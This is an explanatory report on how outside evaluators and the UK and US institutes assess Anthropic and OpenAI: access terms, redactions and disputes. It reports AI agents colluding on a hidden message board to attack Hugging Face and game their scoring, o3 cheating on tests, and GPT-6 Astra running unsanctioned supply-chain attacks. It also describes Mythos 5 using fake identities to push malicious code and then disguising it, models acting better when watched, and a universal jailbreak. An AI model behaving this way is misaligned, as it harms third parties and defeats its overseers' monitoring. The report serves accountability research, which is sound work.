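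According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, or about 28 person-weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens (the units in which labs meter and sell the use of their models), which it used mostly for data analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

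METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate draws on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmark scores into one. METR calculates that progress on that index since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

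Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the first explanation is right, part of the acceleration is an artefact of the measurements.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and calls this judgment substantially uncertain. The uncertainty compounds. At twice the old pace, 80% of the increase means that AI adds 0.8 of the old pace. Over METR's wider range, the same share gives

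0.8 × (1.3 − 1) = 0.24

0.8 × (3 − 1) = 1.6.

So AI might be adding a quarter of the old pace or more than one and a half times it, and error in the 80% could widen the range. METR is more confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

The companion review, published the same day, focuses on this number. METR had access to both the private and public versions of Anthropic's August report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares their wording. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall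 speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

The public sentence was not false if the best estimate was below two, but it reduced an uncertain estimate close to the line to a plain statement that the company had not crossed it. METR restored the uncertainty by judging that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator who had seen only the public version could not have done this.

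### More access, more redaction

METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions in November, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said some items were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

| Published | Anthropic's control over METR's text | What Anthropic removed |
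|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Review before publication, under a confidentiality agreement | Nothing |
| March 2026 | Redaction and veto | Some detail in one minor point |
| May 2026 | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| 20 October 2026 | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| 5 November 2026 (assessment) | Redaction | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic removed almost nothing from METR's earlier reviews, when it had a veto, but it redacted a great deal of the November review, after giving up that veto. The increase probably reflects METR's greater access rather than more secrecy at Anthropic. The earlier reviews mostly criticised arguments that Anthropic had already prepared for the public, so they contained few secrets, whereas in November METR was drawing its own conclusions from raw internal data. A right to redact matters more as evaluators gain access. Anthropic calls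 its redactions narrow, which may be true of the kind of information they cover, but they removed much of the support for METR's conclusions.

It is also unclear how unwelcome the November findings were to Anthropic. An estimate that the company is improving its models twice as fast may alarm regulators but would please investors. White told the Commons committee that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. The October review, in which METR directly criticised Anthropic's safety case, is a better test of METR's independence.

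### Gyges's case against METR

Gyges published the most detailed criticism of the arrangement on 16 September, a month before Anthropic announced the terms. Some of the objections have held up better than others.

Gyges's first criticism is of METR's personal ties to AI companies. METR has disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw, and challenges it to have an accounting firm review its conflicts publicly. The ties have not stopped METR from telling Anthropic that its evidence was inadequate, but friendship is more likely to affect small decisions, such as which redactions to dispute, and the Frontier Risk Report shows that METR makes many of those. An outside review of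 conflicts would cost little compared with METR's budget, and its findings would replace speculation about private lives.

The objection about money is that METR refuses cash from labs but takes tokens, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. METR confirms that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens. It also confirms that it uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so to that extent they subsidise its general work. Because several labs supply tokens, METR depends less on any one of them, but it still has reason to stay on good terms with the industry. With $71 million in new commitments, METR could probably afford to buy the tokens it needs to assess a lab. It could at least publish the value of the free ones.

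Gyges also traces METR's funding to people with a stake in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. It supported the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut this funding tie, but points out that METR recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

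If that grant is part of the $71 million, it is about a seventh of the total. Gyges suspects that the funder always meant the money for METR, but concedes that this is impossible to prove. The overlap is worth disclosing, but it is weaker evidence of bias than a direct payment would be. A donor who invested in Anthropic might want METR to be lenient, or might have funded safety research out of concern about what the company is building.

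Gyges is right about staffing. METR tells the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The November work shows that a small team can answer one well-chosen question in eleven weeks. But two and a half people cannot also verify the company's safety commitments, watch its training runs and report incidents, all of which Amodei's pledge had included. METR has money to hire, but it would need people with rare skills whom the labs also want.

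Gyges also objects that Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes. The October terms did not change that, because a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it, but they did make withdrawal harder to hide. The public now knows that six METR employees have access to Anthropic's systems, so their departure would be news, whereas a company could leave the Frontier Risk Report early unnoticed. Bad publicity may deter a lab from ending an arrangement over one critical review, but it would be a less reliable deterrent if METR found something that threatened the whole business. So far METR has agreed every time that the catastrophic risk was low or very low, so nobody has seen how either side would behave if METR disagreed.

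Amodei's comparison with bank examiners fits METR's staff in where they sit and in much of what they can see. Gyges objects that bank examiners work for the government and can have bankers sent to prison. That overstates an examiner's personal power, since imprisoning anyone takes a prosecutor and a court, but the main point stands. A bank cannot choose its examiner, limit what the examiner tells the regulator, or end the examination.

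The comparison would improve if METR's findings went to someone with authority. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September about incidents involving AI agents, so METR can reach legislators. But the November assessment has the same redactions for senators as for everyone else.

### Publishing the evidence as well as the verdict

Gyges wants a more independent inspector, but Ajeya Cotra's argument for transparent evidence would apply even if the inspector were perfectly independent. Accounting has settled methods, so two competent accountants who check the same books should reach much the same answer. AI risk evaluation lacks such methods, so an evaluator's verdict relies heavily on personal judgment, and other experts with the same evidence might disagree. Cotra wants evaluators to publish their evidence along with their verdict so that those experts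 can assess it.

Parts of METR's November assessment meet this standard. METR published its confidence interval, the range of results from other methods and the awkward figure of 1.4 for all developers. A sceptic can use these to argue that the acceleration is smaller than METR thinks.

The assessment falls short because of redactions to the evidence that persuaded METR most. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to make of it. If the evidence had pointed clearly one way, a trustworthy witness could have summarised it without losing much. Instead, readers have METR's interpretation and cannot form their own, which is the situation where Cotra's argument is strongest.

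Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's assessment led many people to expect faster progress. He thinks that, by a naive extrapolation, AI may be less than a year from full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without needing people. He treats METR's findings as consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI have said about themselves. But outsiders mostly can't see why the findings agree with Anthropic's account, which limits how much the outside check adds.

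Even if Anthropic is right that full publication would speed up other developers, a second evaluator could examine the same material and report only whether it agreed with METR's reading. For now, Anthropic's other evaluators have neither METR's access nor its freedom to publish.

On 4 December, White refused to supply the full text to the parliamentary committee, and its chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) accepts that there is a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argues that this does not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December. The members would need expert help to interpret evidence that METR itself found ambiguous, but with the full text they could judge more easily whether the redactions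 protect trade secrets or spare the company embarrassment.

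## OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors

On 16 November 2026, a month after Anthropic announced its terms with METR, OpenAI announced its own embedded evaluators, whom it calls assessors. They come from METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which tests whether models deceive their developers) and Goodfire (which studies the computations inside models). OpenAI agreed a separate task with each organisation and tied the organisation's access to that task. This is more than it had offered outsiders before but less than Altman had promised in September. By early December, Apollo was publicly complaining that the company had interpreted Apollo's task too narrowly.

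### Short tests of nearly finished models

OpenAI has worked with outside testers since it launched GPT-4, but they often had little time. In 2025, METR complained that it had been given little time to test two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected the models could score higher with more "elicitation effort", meaning work on the prompts and tools that bring out a model's full ability.

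A tester with too little time may miss a dangerous ability but is unlikely to find one that doesn't exist, so rushed testing tends to make a model look safer than it is. METR still noticed that o3 tended to cheat on tests, and it warned that testing before release is not enough alone to manage the risk. OpenAI denied that it was compromising safety. It had told the Future of Life Institute that assessors received early checkpoints of o3, but these are of limited use to assessors who have no time to study them.

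OpenAI explained its testing terms that November. By default, it gave assessors models that it intended to release, and it gave them more access when it thought a test required it. For GPT-5, testers of hacking and biological risks also used versions without the usual safeguards, which let them measure what the model could do when it didn't refuse. Biologists tested their own scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, which OpenAI had trained to answer any request, and scored how much it would help an expert or a novice.

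The contract excerpts that OpenAI published alongside this account gave assessors much less freedom over the results. They required written approval for publications and made an assessor's own findings confidential if they came from an unreleased model, including unreleased "versions and snapshots". If an assessor found that a checkpoint lied to its supervisors, and OpenAI retrained the model and released a version that didn't, the public would benefit from the repair, but the assessor would need OpenAI's permission to reveal that the fault had existed. Without that permission, the public couldn't learn how often OpenAI's training produces such faults. Under one excerpt, confidentiality lapses after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the finding would be mainly of historical interest.

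Testing before release continued into 2026. On 9 July, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol with Apollo Research's assessment of its capacity for deception, sabotage and scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate). The same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### What outsiders could learn about the Hugging Face attack

METR published its investigation of the attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation they were taking part in.

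To establish this, METR needed records of what the agents had done and how they had reasoned at the time, which testing the public version of a model could not provide. The investigation therefore gave METR a view of OpenAI's internal operations that a pre-release test does not. METR was also able to publish findings that made OpenAI's containment look poor, so on this occasion, at least, OpenAI did not use its outside investigators as cover.

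But METR was investigating an incident the public already knew about. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, 2026) points out that OpenAI disclosed the attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Reports followed that other rogue agents had attacked a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites. In at least one case, OpenAI kept quiet for weeks until outside investigators found out. Altman conceded that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

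Koch and the co-authors help AI whistleblowers and are not neutral about OpenAI, but the sequence of events supports their complaint. An evaluator whom a lab invites to study one incident can report on it without fear and still know nothing about the next one. To find incidents the lab has not announced, evaluators need continuing access to its monitoring records, or employees who are free to tell them.

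Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) draws a broader conclusion from the attack. Apollo argues that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development, and gives three reasons why such tests are insufficient:

- A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, for example by starting a rogue deployment or corrupting the training of its successor.
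- Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm.
- Models may recognise that they are being tested and behave better than usual.

Each of these requires a different kind of access. An earlier checkpoint would help an evaluator assess harm before release, but finding out whether anybody reads the alarms takes documents and conversations with staff. If models behave well whenever they detect a test, the most useful evidence may be records of their ordinary work inside the company, which they are less likely to take for a test.

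Apollo concludes that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's. It has an interest in that conclusion because it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Apollo also slightly overstates its case, since an evaluator with the right checkpoints, logs and interviews could answer many of these questions without seeing everything an employee sees. But someone has to decide in advance which records the evaluator needs, and OpenAI mostly makes that decision itself.

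### Altman's pledge and the dismissed researchers

On 12 September Altman called employee-like access for independent evaluators "a great idea" and said OpenAI would provide it too. Ten days later the company published a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's plan for assessors to examine "safety cases", which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of an activity. A safety case has to state its assumptions and any remaining risk.

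OpenAI wanted assessors to ask whether the evidence holds up, whether staff had kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception. These are good questions that testing a finished model cannot fully answer. OpenAI also wanted outsiders to attack its safeguards with "grey box" access, or partial knowledge of how a system works. In return, labs would get time to fix faults before publication and could request redactions.

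Shortly after OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord, the company dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to NPR, Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They deny this and say they do not believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond what their jobs required. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes. Balesni had worked with executives and the board on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning understandable to people. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

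Outsiders can't tell who is right. Koch notes that OpenAI repeated its accusation without publishing further evidence, though an employer may have legitimate reasons not to publish details of a disciplinary case. The researchers know what they did but have obvious reasons to describe it favourably. They may have broken a sensible rule, or OpenAI may have applied a vague rule strictly to people whose contacts it disliked.

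Either explanation could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, because even OpenAI's designated contact can lose his job in a dispute over what he shared. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as an example of misconduct. OpenAI says the policy also forbids retaliation against staff who raise concerns and recognises their right to report to government agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general. METR and Apollo are not government agencies, so employees need OpenAI's authorisation to share information with them.

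Meta's academic partners had already suffered because the company's researchers volunteered so little information. OpenAI's dismissals may make its employees even less forthcoming, whatever access the contracts provide.

### What each assessor examines

The November agreements cover parts of what OpenAI described in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out a task for each organisation.

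| Assessor | Main question | Access | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards detect this? | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; some researchers | Two reports |
| Goodfire | What can a model's internal workings reveal about problems in training? | Model internals | Findings as the work progresses |
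| METR | What misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run did its own tests and monitors miss? | Checkpoints, test and training transcripts, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating? | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | One report, covering released models only |

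Apollo is sending six people for four months. If they all work full-time, that comes to

6 × 17 weeks ≈ 100 person-weeks,

compared with about 28 for METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic. Transluce's pilot lasts only six weeks from early December. It has agreed with OpenAI that they intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but they have not finalised the details.

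OpenAI has little room to choose favourable material for METR, and less than it has with the other three assessors, because METR will examine its largest reinforcement learning run to date. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. METR is to set its own priorities for examining the run, within the agreed access and resources. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR project, which would test whether OpenAI's monitors catch misbehaviour. METR recently stress-tested those monitors in a separate exercise.

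Transluce's question is narrower but useful, because if OpenAI's alignment tests miss deception, every favourable result is weaker evidence, including those for models that Transluce never sees. Its staff may bring some of their own tools and tests, so they can compare the results of OpenAI's methods with those of other methods on the same model.

Goodfire's work is the hardest to count as oversight. OpenAI says, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that its own researchers are the primary audience for Goodfire's assessments and will use them to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, though he welcomes the help. He cites a report by *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But a company that OpenAI recently considered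 buying is not the most natural choice to inspect it, and Goodfire may report the faults it finds only to the people who have to fix them. This work can still make the models safer, and the arrangement would be misleading only if OpenAI counted Goodfire as a fourth independent judge of its safety.

Apollo Research had also worked with OpenAI before, testing training methods meant to prevent scheming. Their joint research found that, as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour what a grader would reward over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. The two have therefore published findings that are awkward for OpenAI, which depends on reinforcement learning. This experience should help Apollo understand how the company works, but its staff may also have to assess safeguards that their own earlier work influenced.

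### The clauses that decide what the public learns

The confidentiality clause in the 2025 excerpts would have barred an assessor from describing its contract. Transluce now has the right to describe the terms of its contract, which limits reputational cover more than any other change since 2025. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's published standard, so that readers can compare them with those of other evaluators.

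Transluce has already used its right to say that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. It can ask for more access as the work proceeds, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would vet people before giving them access to unreleased models, but OpenAI could stretch "conflict of interest" to exclude candidates only because they have criticised it. Transluce has refused payment, which removes one common source of conflict on its own side.

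The most restrictive clause in Transluce's agreement forbids it to publish results on internal-only models, although it will examine at least one. This carries over much of the 2025 rule on unreleased models. It also keeps the public from seeing results on the models whose risks Apollo considers most urgent, since these can cause harm inside the company before any outsider uses them. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but missed deception in the internal one, its public report could include only the first finding. OpenAI could make the results publishable by releasing the model, but it has little reason to release a model it considers unsafe.

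The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee is to receive Transluce's unredacted findings and also hears its appeals. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions first to its contact at the company, then to executives and the committee. It can also go directly to the committee, which is an important protection if the executives are the problem.

How much this helps depends on whether the committee can act. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's corporate restructuring, reports early warning signs that the nonprofit is not supervising the company as closely as the restructuring agreements intended. It suspects that the nonprofit lacks the staff and access to do so, but acknowledges that much of the relevant information is not public. An unredacted report from Transluce would give the committee some of the information it lacks, but not more people to follow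 it up.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This limit rules out the most obvious abuse, though it would be hard to enforce when a finding is both embarrassing and confidential, as many will be. Apollo can still explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

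OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Delay is normal in computer security, where researchers give a company time to fix a weakness before publishing it. It makes less sense for a finding about the company's own conduct, such as staff switching off a monitor, because publication would not help an attacker once the monitor was back on.

More unusually, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

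There is a good reason for some such rule, since employees can be wrong, and a remark over lunch is not the company's considered position. In METR's first review of Anthropic, a request for written confirmation exposed a mistake by making the company check its answer. But attestation also lets OpenAI filter the evidence. Suppose half of the statements Apollo wants to publish are damaging, and OpenAI declines to confirm 60% of those but only 20% of the harmless ones. Among the statements it does confirm, the damaging share is

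0.4 × 0.5 ÷ (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 33%

instead of the true 50%. Among those it declines, the share is

0.6 × 0.5 ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 75%.

These figures are invented, but they show why the right to report a refusal is useful. Readers who see only the confirmed statements get too favourable a picture. If they also know how many statements OpenAI declined to confirm, they can partly correct for this, although they still don't know what the employees said. Because Apollo must take a statement to OpenAI to have it confirmed, the company may be able to guess who made it, especially on a small team. After the October dismissals, that risk could keep some employees quiet.

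### The case for and against narrow access

Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees. Even Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. This rule defeats much of the purpose of having evaluators on site, because employees with serious worries about the company are the least likely to want it informed first.

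Von Arx also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Messages written at the time are valuable because staff didn't write them for an inspector. They would show, for example, whether the final text of a safety case leaves out doubts that engineers had. OpenAI could reasonably object to opening every channel, since most contain product plans and private matters unrelated to safety. That objection is weaker for channels devoted to the training runs and monitors under assessment.

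OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that the attestation process lets them use what they learn informally. Ahmad wrote that OpenAI was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. That fairly describes what METR is due to receive, and starting with a limited pilot is a defensible way to handle trade secrets.

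The plan also differs from the one Altman announced. Korbak called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He is a former employee whom OpenAI dismissed, so he has reason to be harsh, but OpenAI's own presentation gives his claim some support. Mowshowitz notes that the company described the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He thinks the claim about the accord is plausible and hopes the pilots will lead to the deeper access Altman promised.

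### Apollo's dispute over scope

Apollo soon tested the right to describe the terms. In early December, Alex Meinke, its head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo had therefore accepted a compromise and was now complaining that OpenAI had narrowed it further.

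Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Chen was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence a decision while talks continued.

The two accounts may be compatible. OpenAI had promised "selected" models, checkpoints and records for the first stage of a two-stage assessment, but had not publicly said how many. Chen may regard one part of one model's training as a place to start, while Meinke was describing the whole assessment as OpenAI then understood it. If OpenAI widens access at the second stage, the disagreement will have been mostly about timing, but otherwise Apollo will be unable to answer most of the questions it set out to answer.

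Apollo is supposed to assess four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not encourage them to subvert their developers' control, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it. Suppose a reader thinks each claim is 90% likely to be true and, for simplicity, treats them as independent. The chance that all four hold is

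0.9⁴ ≈ 66%.

If Apollo examines training so thoroughly that the reader becomes 99% sure of that claim but learns nothing about the others, the figure rises only to

0.99 × 0.9³ ≈ 72%.

Equally strong evidence for all four would raise it to

0.99⁴ ≈ 96%.

The claims are related, so favorable evidence about training would make the others somewhat more likely. But evidence from one part of one model's training would not settle even the first claim for OpenAI's models in general. Nightingale reached a similar view in a memo, calling the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". Von Arx founded Nightingale, so the memo is a more detailed version of an existing criticism rather than an independent one.

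Apollo's public complaint is a sign of progress, because an assessor bound by the confidentiality terms OpenAI published in 2025 would have had to argue about access in private. Readers might have learned of the problem only from a thin final report, if at all. Chen's irritation also shows that using the right to complain publicly is risky for Apollo, which still has to work with the people it criticised and relies on them for access.

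As of 5 December 2026, none of the four pilots had produced a published report. Transluce's six weeks run until about mid-January, and Apollo's four months end in the spring. But OpenAI is already citing the programme in public debate. Faisal reports that the company has resisted government-led oversight, saying the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, and that it argues the industry can keep itself safe by hosting organisations such as Apollo. Until the assessors publish their findings, that argument depends on their reputations.

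## The UK and US government institutes that test AI models

OpenAI has been giving its models to two government institutes since 2024, although it claims that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate advanced models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Neither institute depends on money from AI labs, and both can draw on intelligence that few universities or nonprofits will see. But labs give them most of their access voluntarily.

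### Who has signed, and which terms are secret

Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US institute in August 2024. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, the institute has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements in May 2026.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes some of the agreements' terms. CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Staff from other parts of government may take part, and the tests can run on classified systems. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

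The announcement leaves out who may publish a result, how long CAISI has to test a model before release, and whether it can ask a company to delay the release, and the terms on these points are secret. NIST also did not list the 40 evaluations, so outsiders cannot tell a model that did badly from one that CAISI never tested.

AISI's terms are not much clearer. OpenAI gave a partial account in 2025, when it told the Future of Life Institute that results from pre-release testing were confidential or needed OpenAI's prior approval. Evaluators could publish freely only if they ran their own tests on the released model. OpenAI did not say whether governments got better terms than nonprofits. Anthropic calls its work with the institutes voluntary, and nothing public suggests that either institute can delay a release under its agreements.

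### Two tests before release

The institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, and both tested its successor, o3, in 2025. The US institute measured how well o3 could help with hacking and biology. The UK institute covered hacking, chemistry, biology and autonomy (how well a model works without supervision), and tested an early version of its safeguards. No outside tester had continuous access for more than about three weeks. OpenAI published excerpts of the institutes' findings in its system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks, and had the final say on what to include.

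In 2026, AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack someone without being asked, whereas the o3 tests had mostly measured what a model could do for an attacker. The testers set the model a hacking exercise and had other AI models simulate everything it touched, so that no real system was at risk, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). GPT-6 Astra went beyond the exercise more often than two earlier OpenAI models. It carried out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of the simulations, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026).

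OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has sections on AISI's tests, as the o3 card did. But AISI also published its own report 25 days later. If AISI still needed OpenAI's approval to publish, OpenAI approved a report that made its newest model look worse than the previous ones.

On 1 December, AISI released *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes how both models found a way into a simulated company network built without any deliberate weakness. This result is weaker evidence of AISI's independence than the September one, because a lab may be pleased to have a government confirm how skilled its model is.

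### What Anthropic gave the institutes and what it changed

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the fullest public account of what the institutes receive. Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. It supplied models with every level of protection, from none to full, so that testers could develop an attack on an easy target before trying a harder one. Testers also received design documents, a record of known weaknesses, the detailed rules for what the classifiers should block, and the score a classifier gave to each attempt. At critical stages, Anthropic and the institutes were in touch every day.

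This is much more access than most university grants provide, since those let researchers see only what a paying customer sees. The testers found a range of weaknesses, some of them after the models were already in public use. Anthropic patched several. In one case it restructured its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that particular attack and left the underlying fault in place. It says other findings helped improve its detection and filtering. MIT's researchers, by contrast, waited months for OpenAI to act on a finding that required only a reminder to take a break.

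The account is Anthropic's own, though, and it has no figures for how many attacks succeeded before and after the changes. It mostly describes weaknesses the company had already fixed, so readers can't tell what the institutes would have done if Anthropic had left one unfixed.

### The GPT-5.5 dispute

The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 came closer to testing that. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that AISI found the model to be the most capable in the world on individual hacking tasks. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. Anthropic had kept a comparable model, Mythos, from the general public, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and relied on safeguards to refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users.

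AISI tested those safeguards too. After six hours of expert work, it found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a whole class of forbidden requests. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said that outside testing it had organized confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified serious jailbreak. AISI could not verify that final version, and OpenAI released the model anyway. OpenAI decided whether the fix was good enough and when to launch, and no official had to agree to either decision.

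Checking the repair properly would have taken much longer than finding the fault. Suppose that testers have the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every hour of work, and that OpenAI's changes raised the average time needed from 6 hours to 60. These assumptions are invented, but they would mean that a second six-hour test finds nothing

e^(−6 ÷ 60) ≈ 90%

of the time, although a jailbreak still exists. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the testers would need about 3 × 60 = 180 hours. An institute that cannot ask for a delay will often be unable to confirm a repair made shortly before launch.

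Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, objects that the public had only OpenAI's word that the repair worked. He accepts that it may have worked and that OpenAI also monitors users and bans suspicious ones, and he does not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous. But he concludes that neither OpenAI nor any other lab should make the final decision on releasing such models, and he calls government testing "limited" if companies have no duty to heed it. This criticism is fair, although AISI's six hours of work still made OpenAI strengthen its safeguards, and readers at least knew that the institute had not verified the result.

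### The test that reached real people

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Its *Incident Report* (2026), published a week later, traces the leak to a test in which several models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had looked for a solution on the real internet. It submitted malicious code to an open-source project, to which anyone can propose changes, and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

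AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub that later agents found and used. The 21% figure may therefore overstate how often the model would start such an attack unaided.

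The incident report is good evidence that a government institute can publish findings a lab would not welcome. It named the model and described the model's deception at length. AISI was also frank about its own mistakes. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, a combination it had judged acceptable for weaker models and had not reconsidered in time. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible within its limits. Nobody monitored the runs live, and the security team noticed the activity three days after it began.

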